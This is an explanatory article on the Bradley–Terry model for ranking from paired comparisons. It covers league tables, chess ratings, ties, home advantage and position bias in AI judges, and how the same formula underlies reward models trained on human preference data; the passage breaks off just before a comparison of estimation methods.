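# Ranking from paired comparisons in sport and its relation to learning from human preference data

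## What do a league table and a reward model have in common?

A paired comparison records which of two items beat the other, or which one a judge preferred, on one occasion. Examples include a tennis match and a taster's choice between two cups of coffee. Statisticians can turn a set of such results into one number per item, then use those numbers to rank the items and forecast the results of new comparisons.

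The usual tool for ranking from paired comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a one-line formula for the chance that one item beats another. Chess ratings are based on it, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses in college sport, wine tasting, animal behaviour and the choice of fonts. AI developers use it to rank AI models from users' votes and to train reward models, which are neural networks that score an AI model's answers. The score is meant to reflect how well people would like the answer.

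### Why counting wins is not enough

If every team in a league plays every other team equally often, the organisers can rank the teams by counting wins. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in the 1920s that these win totals put the teams in the same order as the more elaborate calculation in the Bradley–Terry model. *Introductory note to 1928*, Glickman's essay on Zermelo's paper, sets out this result. An ordinary league table is therefore already a Bradley–Terry ranking, if one ignores draws. When the schedule is uneven, the two methods can rank the teams differently.

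Suppose four teams have played 22 games, with these results:

| Team | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Wins over D | Won | Played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 3 | – | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 3 | – | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 7 | 9 |

Team B has the most wins, but it also played the most games. Ranking by the share of games won puts D on top, with 7 out of 9, which seems fairer but still ignores who played whom. C won a third of its games and A slightly less, but half of A's games were against D, the hardest opponent, compared with only a third of C's. B and D never met, so we can only rank them by how each did against A and C. The results also depend partly on luck, so the table would almost certainly look different if the same teams replayed the same 22 games.

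### The formula

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number, its strength, and makes the chances of winning proportional to the strengths. If A has strength $s_A$ and B has strength $s_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

If A has strength 3 and its opponent has strength 1, A wins with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The odds are 3 to 1, the same as the ratio of their strengths.

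Most modern work uses logarithms instead. An item's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, and the log-odds of a win is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In those terms the model becomes a subtraction: the log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's. To get back to a probability one applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

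$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Strengths of 3 and 1 correspond to scores of about 1.10 and 0, and $\sigma(1.10)$ is 75% again. A score lead of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The curve flattens at the top, so a favourite who improves further gains little against a weak opponent.

For the four teams above, the strengths that best fit the results are about 2.27 for D, 1.04 for B, 0.66 for C and 0.64 for A. A and C are nearly level because the model allows for A's harder schedule. The model also gives D a 69% chance of beating B, though the two have never played each other. That forecast relies on the strong assumption that a single number describes a team against every opponent. It is also a rough estimate, since there are only four to eight games behind each pairing.

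### Only differences count

Multiplying every strength by ten doesn't change the win probabilities, so 30 against 10 gives 75%, just as 3 against 1 does. The equivalent for scores is adding the same constant to each one. The results therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, however many games the teams play. Statisticians set that level by convention, either making the scores sum to zero or setting one chosen item's score to zero, as the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains.

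Ratings are also meaningful only relative to one another. A rating is a published estimate of a score, often on another scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 3-to-1 favourite leads by about 191 points, but a rating of 1,500 means nothing until one knows the other players' ratings. For this reason, Bradley and Terry advised anyone weighing differences between items to use logarithms, which they observed "occur on a linear scale", in a passage from their 1952 paper that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces.

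### The comparison graph

A comparison graph shows which differences a set of results can settle. It has a point for every item and a link between any two items that have met. For the four teams, the graph is a square without diagonals, because A has met B, B has met C, C has met D and D has met A. B and D have not met, so the estimate of the gap between them comes entirely from the two paths that connect them, one through A and one through C.

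Now take two national leagues whose teams never play abroad. The graph falls into two pieces. One can add 5 to every score in one of the leagues, and every recorded result stays exactly as probable as before, so the results cannot show which league is stronger. More games inside the leagues would not help. Only games between them would. Fang and colleagues accordingly treat a connected graph, one with a path between any two items, as a necessary condition for a ranking of all the items together. (It is not quite sufficient. An unbeaten team causes a different sort of trouble when one tries to estimate its score.)

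Connection is a much weaker requirement than having everyone play everyone. Fang and colleagues mention the problem of ranking today's tennis players alongside past champions, which involves tens of thousands of players over a long period. Most of those pairs never played each other, and many never could have, but chains of common opponents still connect them.

The method works for tasters as well as athletes. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses an experiment in which people tasted four versions of a product and made 372 choices between pairs, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted strengths are 0.229 for version 3 and 0.143 for version 4, which give version 3 a 62% chance of being preferred to version 4. This estimate is based entirely on how the two versions fared against versions 1 and 2.

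### Where the model came from

Psychologists used this method to study human judgement slightly before it was applied to sport. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone was studying how people compare lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting and children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two things on several occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each look at an item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The proportion of times one item wins then measures how far apart the two typical values are.

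Thurstone used the bell curve where the Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, and according to Hamilton and colleagues the two usually give very similar results in practice. Thurstone wrote that the psychological scale "is at best an artificial construct", and the investigator may put its zero anywhere.

Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, published the formula a year later, in a paper on chess tournaments that many authors date to 1929. His main concern was tournaments in which the players had not all played the same number of games, but he also objected to ranking players by total wins in complete tournaments. If a master beats 20 weak players once each, and the weak players also play one another, the master wins 20 games and the others average 9.5. The totals then make the master look only about twice as good as the others, however weak they are. Zermelo tried his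 method on the New York tournament of 1924, which the former world champion Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, who was also a mathematician, wrote to him in appreciation. Hardly anybody else noticed the method, and according to Glickman, little work was done in the field for about the next 25 years.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952. Bradley's interest came from sensory testing, where, as he later explained, people judge more easily and tire less if they face only a few samples at a time. In one example from the 1952 paper, two judges each compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets, judging every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the pork from diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second preferred it in seven of ten. Pooling their choices made the diets look much alike and hid the judges' disagreement.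 This problem doesn't arise in chess, where the result doesn't depend on a judge's preference. The paper that gave the model its name therefore already contained a small example of a difficulty that matters a good deal for AI.

Bradley and Terry did not cite Zermelo, and neither did Arpad Elo, whose rating system for American chess dates from the early 1960s. Glickman suspects that none of them had heard of Zermelo's paper.

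### AI models and their answers as contestants

The AI models discussed here are mostly language models, neural networks that write text in reply to a prompt (a user's question or instruction). It is hard to say in absolute terms how good such a model is, but easier to show someone two replies and ask which is better.

The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Each vote is treated as a match between the two models, and the resulting ranking is an ordinary league table. There are few enough models for each to play a great many matches.

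For a reward model, the contestants are individual answers. Developers start with preference data, which show which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. The judges are often paid annotators, but they can also be users or other AI models. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use these comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for this data at around $500,000.

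As in sport, a win in these data shows only that one competitor beat another. The preferred answer and the one it beat may both be wrong, as Lambert points out. Developers also discard the margin of victory, as a league does when it awards the same points for 1–0 and 6–0. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one answer to strongly for the other, but the company trained its reward model only on which answer they favoured.

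The reward model then takes over the role of the strengths. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score it gives to answer $y$ under prompt $x$. The chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

which is the formula for the four teams with different letters. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as they can. What has changed is where the scores come from. A football team plays often enough to earn a score of its own, whereas a given answer may appear in one comparison and never again. The network therefore computes the score from the text of the prompt and the answer, which also lets it score answers that no judge has ever seen.

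Judges only compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparison graph splits into a separate league for each prompt, often with just two teams in it. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave every probability in the data unchanged. If a reward model gives a poem 4 and a piece of tax advice 2, that difference comes from the network and not from any judge's choice between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. Even within one prompt, the score combines several qualities, among which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness and honesty, and the data record which answer won but not the reason.

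Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) credits the method to Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits it with making language models markedly more helpful, truthful and controllable. A bad estimate matters more here than in a league, where an overrated team's next matches soon correct the mistake. When a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the language model learns to write more answers of that kind.

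## Why use this formula, and what does it assume?

Many curves could turn a gap between two scores into a chance of winning. For a ranking, almost any curve will do if it rises steadily and passes through 50% when the scores are level. Hamilton and colleagues collected several derivations that support choosing the logistic curve. These derivations have quite different starting points, and each makes its own assumptions.

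### Noisy performances

Thurstone's idea of fluctuating impressions works for sport too. On the day, each team's performance equals its score plus some luck, and the better performance wins. The formula then depends on the distribution of the luck. If it follows the bell curve, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi(u_A - u_B),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and the unit of the scores is the standard deviation of the difference in luck.

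The Bradley–Terry model follows if the luck has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The chance that Gumbel luck falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Since $s_A = e^{u_A}$, the chance that A's whole performance falls below $x$ is $\exp(-s_A e^{-x})$. To find A's chance of winning, one takes each level $x$ that A might reach, multiplies its probability density by the chance that B falls short of it, and adds up:

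$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int s_A e^{-x} \exp\big(-(s_A + s_B)e^{-x}\big)\,dx = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967 for why luck might follow the Gumbel distribution. Suppose an impression is made up of a great many small stimuli. The impression follows the bell curve if the mind averages them, but it usually follows the Gumbel curve if the mind registers only the strongest one. The stimuli are hypothetical, so it's hard to count this argument as evidence.

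A sporting version that is easier to believe has each team scoring goals at random at a steady rate, with the first goal winning the game. A team's chance of winning is then its scoring rate divided by the sum of the two teams' rates, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with scoring rates as strengths. If the winner is instead the first team to reach a large number of goals, the win probability approaches the one given by the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

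The two models' forecasts differ noticeably only when one side is much stronger. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry then gives A a 90% chance against C, and Thurstone–Mosteller gives 91%. If C also beats D 75% of the time, A's chance against D is 96.4% under Bradley–Terry and 97.8% under Thurstone–Mosteller. It would take many games between such unequal opponents to show which forecast is more accurate.

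The formula also assumes that each contestant's luck is independent of the other's, and that luck varies by the same amount for everyone. An erratic player and a steady one with the same average therefore get the same score and the same forecasts.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. Under his choice axiom, when a person chooses one item from a set, the ratio between the chances of choosing A and choosing B stays the same whatever else is on offer. If people choosing from a full menu pick soup 30% of the time and salad 10%, then with only those two left they must pick soup three times as often as salad, or 75% of the time. The chances from the full menu can therefore serve as the strengths in the formula.

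The standard objection to the axiom is that it gives implausible probabilities when two options are nearly identical. For example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under the axiom, the ratio of driving to taking the red bus must stay at 1 to 1, and the commuter doesn't care about colour, so each option now has a probability of a third. The chance of driving has fallen from a half to a third, but we would expect it to stay at a half, with the two buses splitting the other half. Fang and colleagues mention this paradox, and add that people often use the axiom anyway because it makes the mathematics tractable.

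Near-duplicates can still cause a problem in paired comparisons, even though they can't split a vote when only two options are offered. Suppose the red bus is a penny cheaper than the blue one, so 99% of commuters prefer it, while half choose the car when it is compared with either bus. No set of strengths can produce this pattern, because two items that are both level with the car must be level with each other. The noise in commuters' preferences is not independent here, since whatever makes a commuter like one bus that morning also makes them like the other. Two drafts of the same answer, one with a spelling mistake, could cause the same problem in preference data.

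### Maximum entropy

Another derivation assumes nothing about how choices are made. It requires only that each contestant's expected number of wins, given its schedule, equal the number it actually won. In the four-team example, D played A five times and C four times. The fitted strengths give D a 78% chance of beating A and a 77% chance of beating C, so D's expected number of wins is 7.0, matching the 7 it won.

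Many sets of probabilities would satisfy this condition, so one needs a rule for choosing among them. The maximum entropy rule picks the set that is least committal, meaning closest to coin tosses. Write $p_{ij}$ for the chance that $i$ beats $j$ and $m_{ij}$ for the number of games between them. The quantity to maximise is

$$H = -\sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\big[p_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (1 - p_{ij})\log(1 - p_{ij})\big].$$

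The usual technique for maximising under constraints attaches a multiplier $u_i$ to the condition on contestant $i$'s wins. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_{ij}$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = u_i - u_j,$$

so the multipliers turn out to be the scores.

The weak point is the plausible-sounding condition that a team's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. Hamilton and colleagues point out that this ignores the distortion that comes from having few games. For example, a team that has won all three of its games would have to have been certain of winning them. Luce also doubted that maximum entropy had much to do with how people choose.

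### Win totals carry all the information

For a fixed schedule, the fitted Bradley–Terry strengths depend only on how many games each contestant won, not on whom they beat. In the table of four teams, reversing one of A's wins over B, one of B's over C, one of C's over D and one of D's over A leaves every team with the same number of wins. The fitted strengths therefore stay the same, even though D's record against C goes from 3–1 to 4–0.

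Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that the argument also runs backwards. If win totals carry all the information about the scores, then a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must be exactly as probable as the same cycle in reverse, since each team wins once either way. Rearranging that condition gives a rule for odds:

$$\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{p_{CA}}.$$

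If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Because the odds multiply, their logarithms add, so each contestant can have a single score, and the difference between two contestants' scores is the log-odds that one beats the other.

This is probably the best argument for using the model in sport, where counting wins is already the accepted way to rank a complete league. It does rule out an idea that many fans would find natural, that beating a strong team should earn more than beating a weak one. Hamilton and colleagues give an example with five teams that play each other once. Team E wins only one game, but it is against A, which finishes joint top. An undamped form of PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, ranks E joint first on the strength of that win. Bradley–Terry ranks it joint last, with the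 other team that won once. (The strength of opponents still matters when schedules differ, because a harder schedule lowers the number of wins one would expect.)

Hamilton and colleagues take the number and variety of these derivations as a sign that the model suits many settings, but they acknowledge that several are nearly restatements of one another. Luce's axiom, the property of win totals, and maximum entropy under the condition on wins all lead to the rule that odds multiply. The derivations are therefore less independent than they look, and none of them can show that the rule holds for a particular group of tasters or annotators.

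### What follows for three items

The model implies strong stochastic transitivity. If A is at least even against B, and B is at least even against C, then A's chance against C is at least as large as either of those chances:

$$p_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{BC} \ge \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

If A is favoured over B and B over C, A's chance against C is at least as high as either of those two chances. This is because A's lead over C equals its lead over B plus B's lead over C, and a larger lead means a larger chance. Any other rising curve gives the same property, so the Thurstone–Mosteller model has it too. Bradley–Terry also fixes the exact chance. If A has a 60% chance against B, and B has a 60% chance against C, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a chance of about 69%.

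The model is very restrictive. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own win probability, but the model describes them all with 99 score differences. It also can't represent circular patterns like rock, paper, scissors, a failure that a later section discusses.

### When the noise comes from the judges

The noise in a football result comes mostly from the teams' performance, which might change if they replayed the match, and the referee's opinion of them has little to do with it. When people compare two written answers, the answers stay the same every time, so the noise comes from the person reading them.

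Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what one must assume for the formula to apply to annotators. Their first assumption is that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true utility $r(x, y)$, a fixed number. Next, each annotator sees that utility through a personal bias $b$, and always picks the answer that looks better to them. So annotator $j$ prefers $y_1$ when

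$$r(x, y_1) + b_j(x, y_1) > r(x, y_2) + b_j(x, y_2).$$

The last assumption is that the difference between an annotator's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y_1$ is then $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$. Independent Gumbel biases would produce logistic differences, so this is the noisy-performance derivation with the randomness in the annotators' biases instead of the players' performances. If the differences are normally distributed instead, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model again.

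On this account, a 75% chance means that three out of four annotators prefer A and each would give the same answer if asked again, rather than that A would win three out of four replays. Thurstone's own subjects, however, changed their answers from one occasion to the next. Sun and colleagues note that one can also derive the formula with fixed opinions and randomness in the contest. A single vote per pair is consistent with either account, so distinguishing them would require asking the same people twice.

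The third assumption looks the most doubtful. The logistic distribution is centred on zero, so biases have to cancel out across annotators. If most annotators are too fond of long answers, their biases don't cancel, and the estimated utility of long answers will be too high. The spread of the biases also has to be the same for every prompt, but people presumably disagree more about poems than about arithmetic. If so, a model with one spread for both will underestimate the differences in quality between poems. The first assumption, that there is a single true utility, is doubtful if annotators want different things, which another section discusses.

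### Home ground, and the answer shown first

The basic model has no place for home advantage, but it is easy to add. One includes an extra term in the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = u_A - u_B + \delta z,$$

where $z$ is 1 if A is at home and −1 if B is. In terms of strengths, the home team's strength is multiplied by $e^{\delta}$. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the same formula for taste tests, in which people may favour a sample simply because it came first.

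*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a statistics package, fits this model to the results of seven baseball teams. Milwaukee has the highest score, 1.62, Detroit is second with 1.48, and the weakest team, Baltimore, is set to zero. The home effect is 0.30, which multiplies the home team's odds by 1.35. The unrounded gap between Milwaukee and Detroit is 0.144, which gives these forecasts:

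| Venue | Log-odds for Milwaukee | Milwaukee's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 0.144 + 0.302 = 0.446 | 61% |
| Neutral ground | 0.144 | 54% |
| Detroit | 0.144 − 0.302 = −0.158 | 46% |

Detroit is the favourite when it hosts Milwaukee, even though Milwaukee is the better team. The estimate of the home effect is fairly rough, with a standard error of 0.13, so the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.05 to 1.75.

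In judging, the counterpart of home ground is the position in which an answer appears. For some AI judges, position has a far larger effect than any home advantage. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18 AI judges, using pairs of answers that the judges had seen in both orders. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer more than 99% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which this judge's verdict changed when the order did. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of them, and the first both times in one. Because judges differ this much, each needs its own $\delta$.

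Human judges are harder to test, because someone who sees the same pair again may remember their earlier answer. For that reason, *FiRE* (2026), a study of ranking machine translations, did not run the test on its human annotators.

The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders and average the results, much as a league has each pair of teams play home and away. This stops either answer from gaining an unfair lead, but it still makes the difference between them look smaller than it is. For example, a judge might pick the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If two answers' scores differ by 1, the better one would win 73% of the time if position had no effect. With this judge, it wins 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, an average of only 60%.

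Liu and colleagues show that for nearly equal answers, the apparent difference shrinks to about $1 - D^2$ of its true size, where $D$ is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equal answers minus its chance of picking the second. For the judge above, $D$ is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. In the baseball data, $D$ is only 0.15 and the factor is 0.98, so a balanced schedule is good enough. Leaving the home effect out of the baseball model lowers Milwaukee's score only from 1.62 to 1.58.

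The shrinkage matters most when analysts also estimate how closely each judge's choices follow quality. They can mistake a judge that strongly favors answers in one position for one that cannot tell good answers from bad. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that claude-v1 ranked first when they ignored position effects, but GPT-4 ranked first when they included them, in agreement with human votes.

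### Ties

There are two standard ways to allow for ties, and they rest on different ideas about what a tie is. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold. With a parameter $\kappa \ge 1$ that grows with the threshold, this gives

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + \kappa s_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\kappa^2 - 1)\,s_A s_B}{(s_A + \kappa s_B)(\kappa s_A + s_B)}.$$

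Davidson, in 1970, wanted to keep Luce's rule that the odds of A winning against B winning equal the ratio of their strengths. He made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With a parameter $\nu \ge 0$ for how common ties are,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B + \nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}{s_A + s_B + \nu\sqrt{s_A s_B}}.$$

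Setting $\kappa = 2$ or $\nu = 1$ makes equal contestants tie a third of the time. With strengths of 3 and 1, the models then give:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Ratio of A's wins to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 75% | – | 25% | 3 |
| Rao–Kupper | 60% | 26% | 14% | 4.2 |
| Davidson | 52% | 30% | 17% | 3 |

Davidson's version suits leagues that give two points for a win and one for a draw. In a balanced schedule, it ranks teams in the same order as those points do, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). Football gives three points for a win, so it needs a different model. A cruder method counts a tie as half a win for each side. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* reports that in its examples this gave much the same results as the more elaborate analyses, after rescaling.

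All of these methods assume that ties depend only on the gap between the two scores. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 chess games between players rated within 200 points of each other. Draws were more common between stronger players, even for the same gap in rating, so he added a term that lets the chance of a draw rise with the players' average strength. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) likewise found that one tie parameter could not describe the ties across all pairs of chatbots.

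Developers who train on preference data often discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tried keeping them in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. For translation, they created near-ties by pairing translations with almost the same automatic quality score. Adding these pairs to the training data made the ordinary method do worse, since it has to treat one translation in each pair as the winner. When they replaced Bradley–Terry with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula, they could label the pairs as ties and add them without that drop in performance.

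### Margins of victory

Throwing away the margin also wastes information, since a judge who strongly prefers an answer has told us more than one who slightly prefers it. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, give a general formula for graded results. Let $r$ be the result, positive if A did better and larger for a bigger margin, and let $f(r)$ describe how often each result occurs between equal items. Then

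$$P(r) \propto f(r)\,e^{r(u_A - u_B)}.$$

If the only possible results are ½ for a win and −½ for a loss, and both are equally likely when the two sides are equally strong, the formula gives the Bradley–Terry model. Allowing 0 for a tie gives Davidson's model. Fageot and colleagues use 1 and −1 instead of ½ and −½, which makes all the scores half the usual size. The results can also lie on a continuous scale, such as the position of a slider.

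Part of the motivation was Tournesol, a website whose contributors judge which of two videos it should recommend more often. Fageot and colleagues prove that if all scores are pulled slightly towards zero, a bigger margin always raises the winner's estimated score. If the margins also have an upper limit, a single freak comparison can distort the scores only by a limited amount, which is useful because misclicks are common on such sites. The formula assumes that a given margin means the same thing whoever reports it. That seems reasonable for goals, but one annotator's "strongly prefer" may be another's "slightly prefer".

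### Three or more items

For races and ranked lists, the usual extension is the Plackett–Luce model. It fills the places from the top down, choosing each time among the remaining items with chances proportional to their strengths. For three items,

$$P(A \text{ first, } B \text{ second, } C \text{ third}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B + s_C} \times \frac{s_B}{s_B + s_C}.$$

If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, they finish in that order with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. A finishes ahead of B 60% of the time, the same probability that Bradley–Terry gives for a race between just those two. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each strength and sorting the results from highest to lowest gives the same model.

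The Plackett–Luce model faces the bus objection in its original form because it obeys Luce's axiom. If a judge picks the best of several answers and two of them are near copies, the model will overstate how many first places the copies take from the rest. The model also does not allow ties, but *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's treatment of ties to choices among three or more items.

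## How are scores worked out from results?

The formulas so far turn scores into chances of winning, but in practice the scores must be estimated from the results. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed results most probable.

In a league of three teams, A, B and C, each pair plays four games. A wins three of its four games against B and three of four against C, and B wins three of four against C. A therefore has six wins, B has four and C has two.

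### The likelihood

The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the model gives to the results that actually occurred. If the games are independent of one another, one finds it by multiplying together the chances of all the individual results. With $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$,

$$L(u) = \prod_{i \neq j} \sigma(u_i - u_j)^{w_{ij}}.$$

Here are three guesses at the scores, with the likelihood of the league's twelve results under each:

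| Scores of A, B and C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 4,096 |
| 1.10, 0, −1.10 | 75% | 75% | 90% | 1 in 1,230 |
| 0.756, 0, −0.756 | 68% | 68% | 82% | 1 in 990 |

The last row contains the maximum likelihood estimates. Adding the same constant to all three scores leaves the probability of the results unchanged, and any other change lowers it.

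### Expected wins equal actual wins

To find those estimates, it is easier to work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j).$$

The slope of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$. Raising $i$'s score therefore makes each of its wins more probable, at a rate equal to the chance that it would have lost. It also makes each of its losses less probable, at a rate equal to the chance that it would have won. With $p_{ij}$ for the chance that $i$ beats $j$ and $m_{ij}$ for the number of games between them, the total is

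$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j \big[w_{ij}(1 - p_{ij}) - w_{ji}\,p_{ij}\big] = \sum_j w_{ij} - \sum_j m_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The first sum on the right is the number of games $i$ won, and the second is the number it was expected to win under the model. If a team has won more than expected, raising its score increases the likelihood. At the maximum every slope is zero, so each team's expected wins equal its actual wins. This equality was the premise of the maximum entropy argument, but here it follows from maximising the likelihood. The log-likelihood also curves downwards in every direction that changes the win probabilities, so it has at most one peak and a search can't get stuck on a lower one.

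The extended models have similar conditions. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, adding a home-ground term also requires home teams' expected wins to equal their actual wins over the season. In Davidson's model for ties, each team's expected points must equal its actual points, and the expected number of ties must equal the actual number. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, however, a team's expected and actual wins can differ slightly because the model's slope gives some games more weight than others.

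### Why 68% and 82%, when A won 75% of both?

In the three-team league, B won as often as it lost, and A's record is the mirror image of C's. The scores are therefore $u$, 0 and $-u$ for some number $u$, and A's condition is

$$4\sigma(u) + 4\sigma(2u) = 6.$$

The solution is $u \approx 0.756$, which gives A a 68% chance against B and an 82% chance against C. Over four games against each, A's expected wins are 2.72 against B and 3.28 against C, or 6 in total. The fit only has to match A's total wins, not A's record against each opponent.

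Suppose A, B and C each play one another four times, and A beats B three times, B beats C three times, and A beats C three times. No set of scores can match all three records, because in this model odds multiply. If A were a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B a 3-to-1 favourite over C, A would be a 9-to-1 favourite over C and would win 3.6 games out of four on average, rather than three. The best fit lowers the odds in the first two pairings to 2.13 to 1, which makes A a 4.54-to-1 favourite over C.

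Whether 82% or 75% is the better forecast depends on how much data there is. If each pair had its own win probability, with no scores, the best fit would be 75% for every pair. The likelihood would be about 1 in 850, compared with 1 in 990 for the model, so the twelve games are almost no evidence against the model. A and C played only four games against each other, so it seems reasonable to let B's games count towards their forecast. With 400 games per pair in the same proportions, the evidence against the model would be overwhelming, and 75% would be the better forecast.

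### Zermelo's iteration

With more than a few teams, no formula gives the scores directly, so one starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Zermelo's method uses strengths. It multiplies each team's strength by its actual wins divided by its expected wins:

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i \times \frac{\text{actual wins}}{\text{expected wins}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j m_{ij}/(s_i + s_j)}.$$

If all three teams start with strength 1, the model expects each to win four of its eight games. A won six, so its strength rises to 6/4 = 1.5. Using A's new strength, the model expects B to win only 3.6 games. B won four, so its strength rises to 1.11. Using both new strengths, the model expects C to win 3.49 games. C won two, so its strength falls to 0.57. After this one round, taking logarithms of the strengths and shifting them to sum to zero gives scores of 0.42, 0.12 and −0.54.

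These scores are still far from the answer. Multiplying A's strength by 1.5 raised its expected wins only from 4 to 4.8, because a team that already wins most of its games gains less from being stronger. Each round therefore tends to adjust the scores too little, so many rounds may be needed.

### A faster version

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation into a different update:

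$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j/(s_i + s_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(s_i + s_j)}.$$

The numerator of the first fraction adds up a team's wins, weighting each by the chance that the team would have lost, so an upset counts for more than a routine win. The denominator adds up its losses, weighting each by the chance that it would have won. The two sums are equal when the team's expected wins match its actual wins, so both methods give the same final scores.

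On the first step, A has six wins that each count ½ and two losses that each count ½, so its strength triples. That is exactly right for the moment. With strength 3 against two opponents of strength 1, A expects to win six games out of eight. In fact, Newman's update finds the best strength in a single step whenever a team's opponents are all equally strong. The first three rounds of the two methods look like this:

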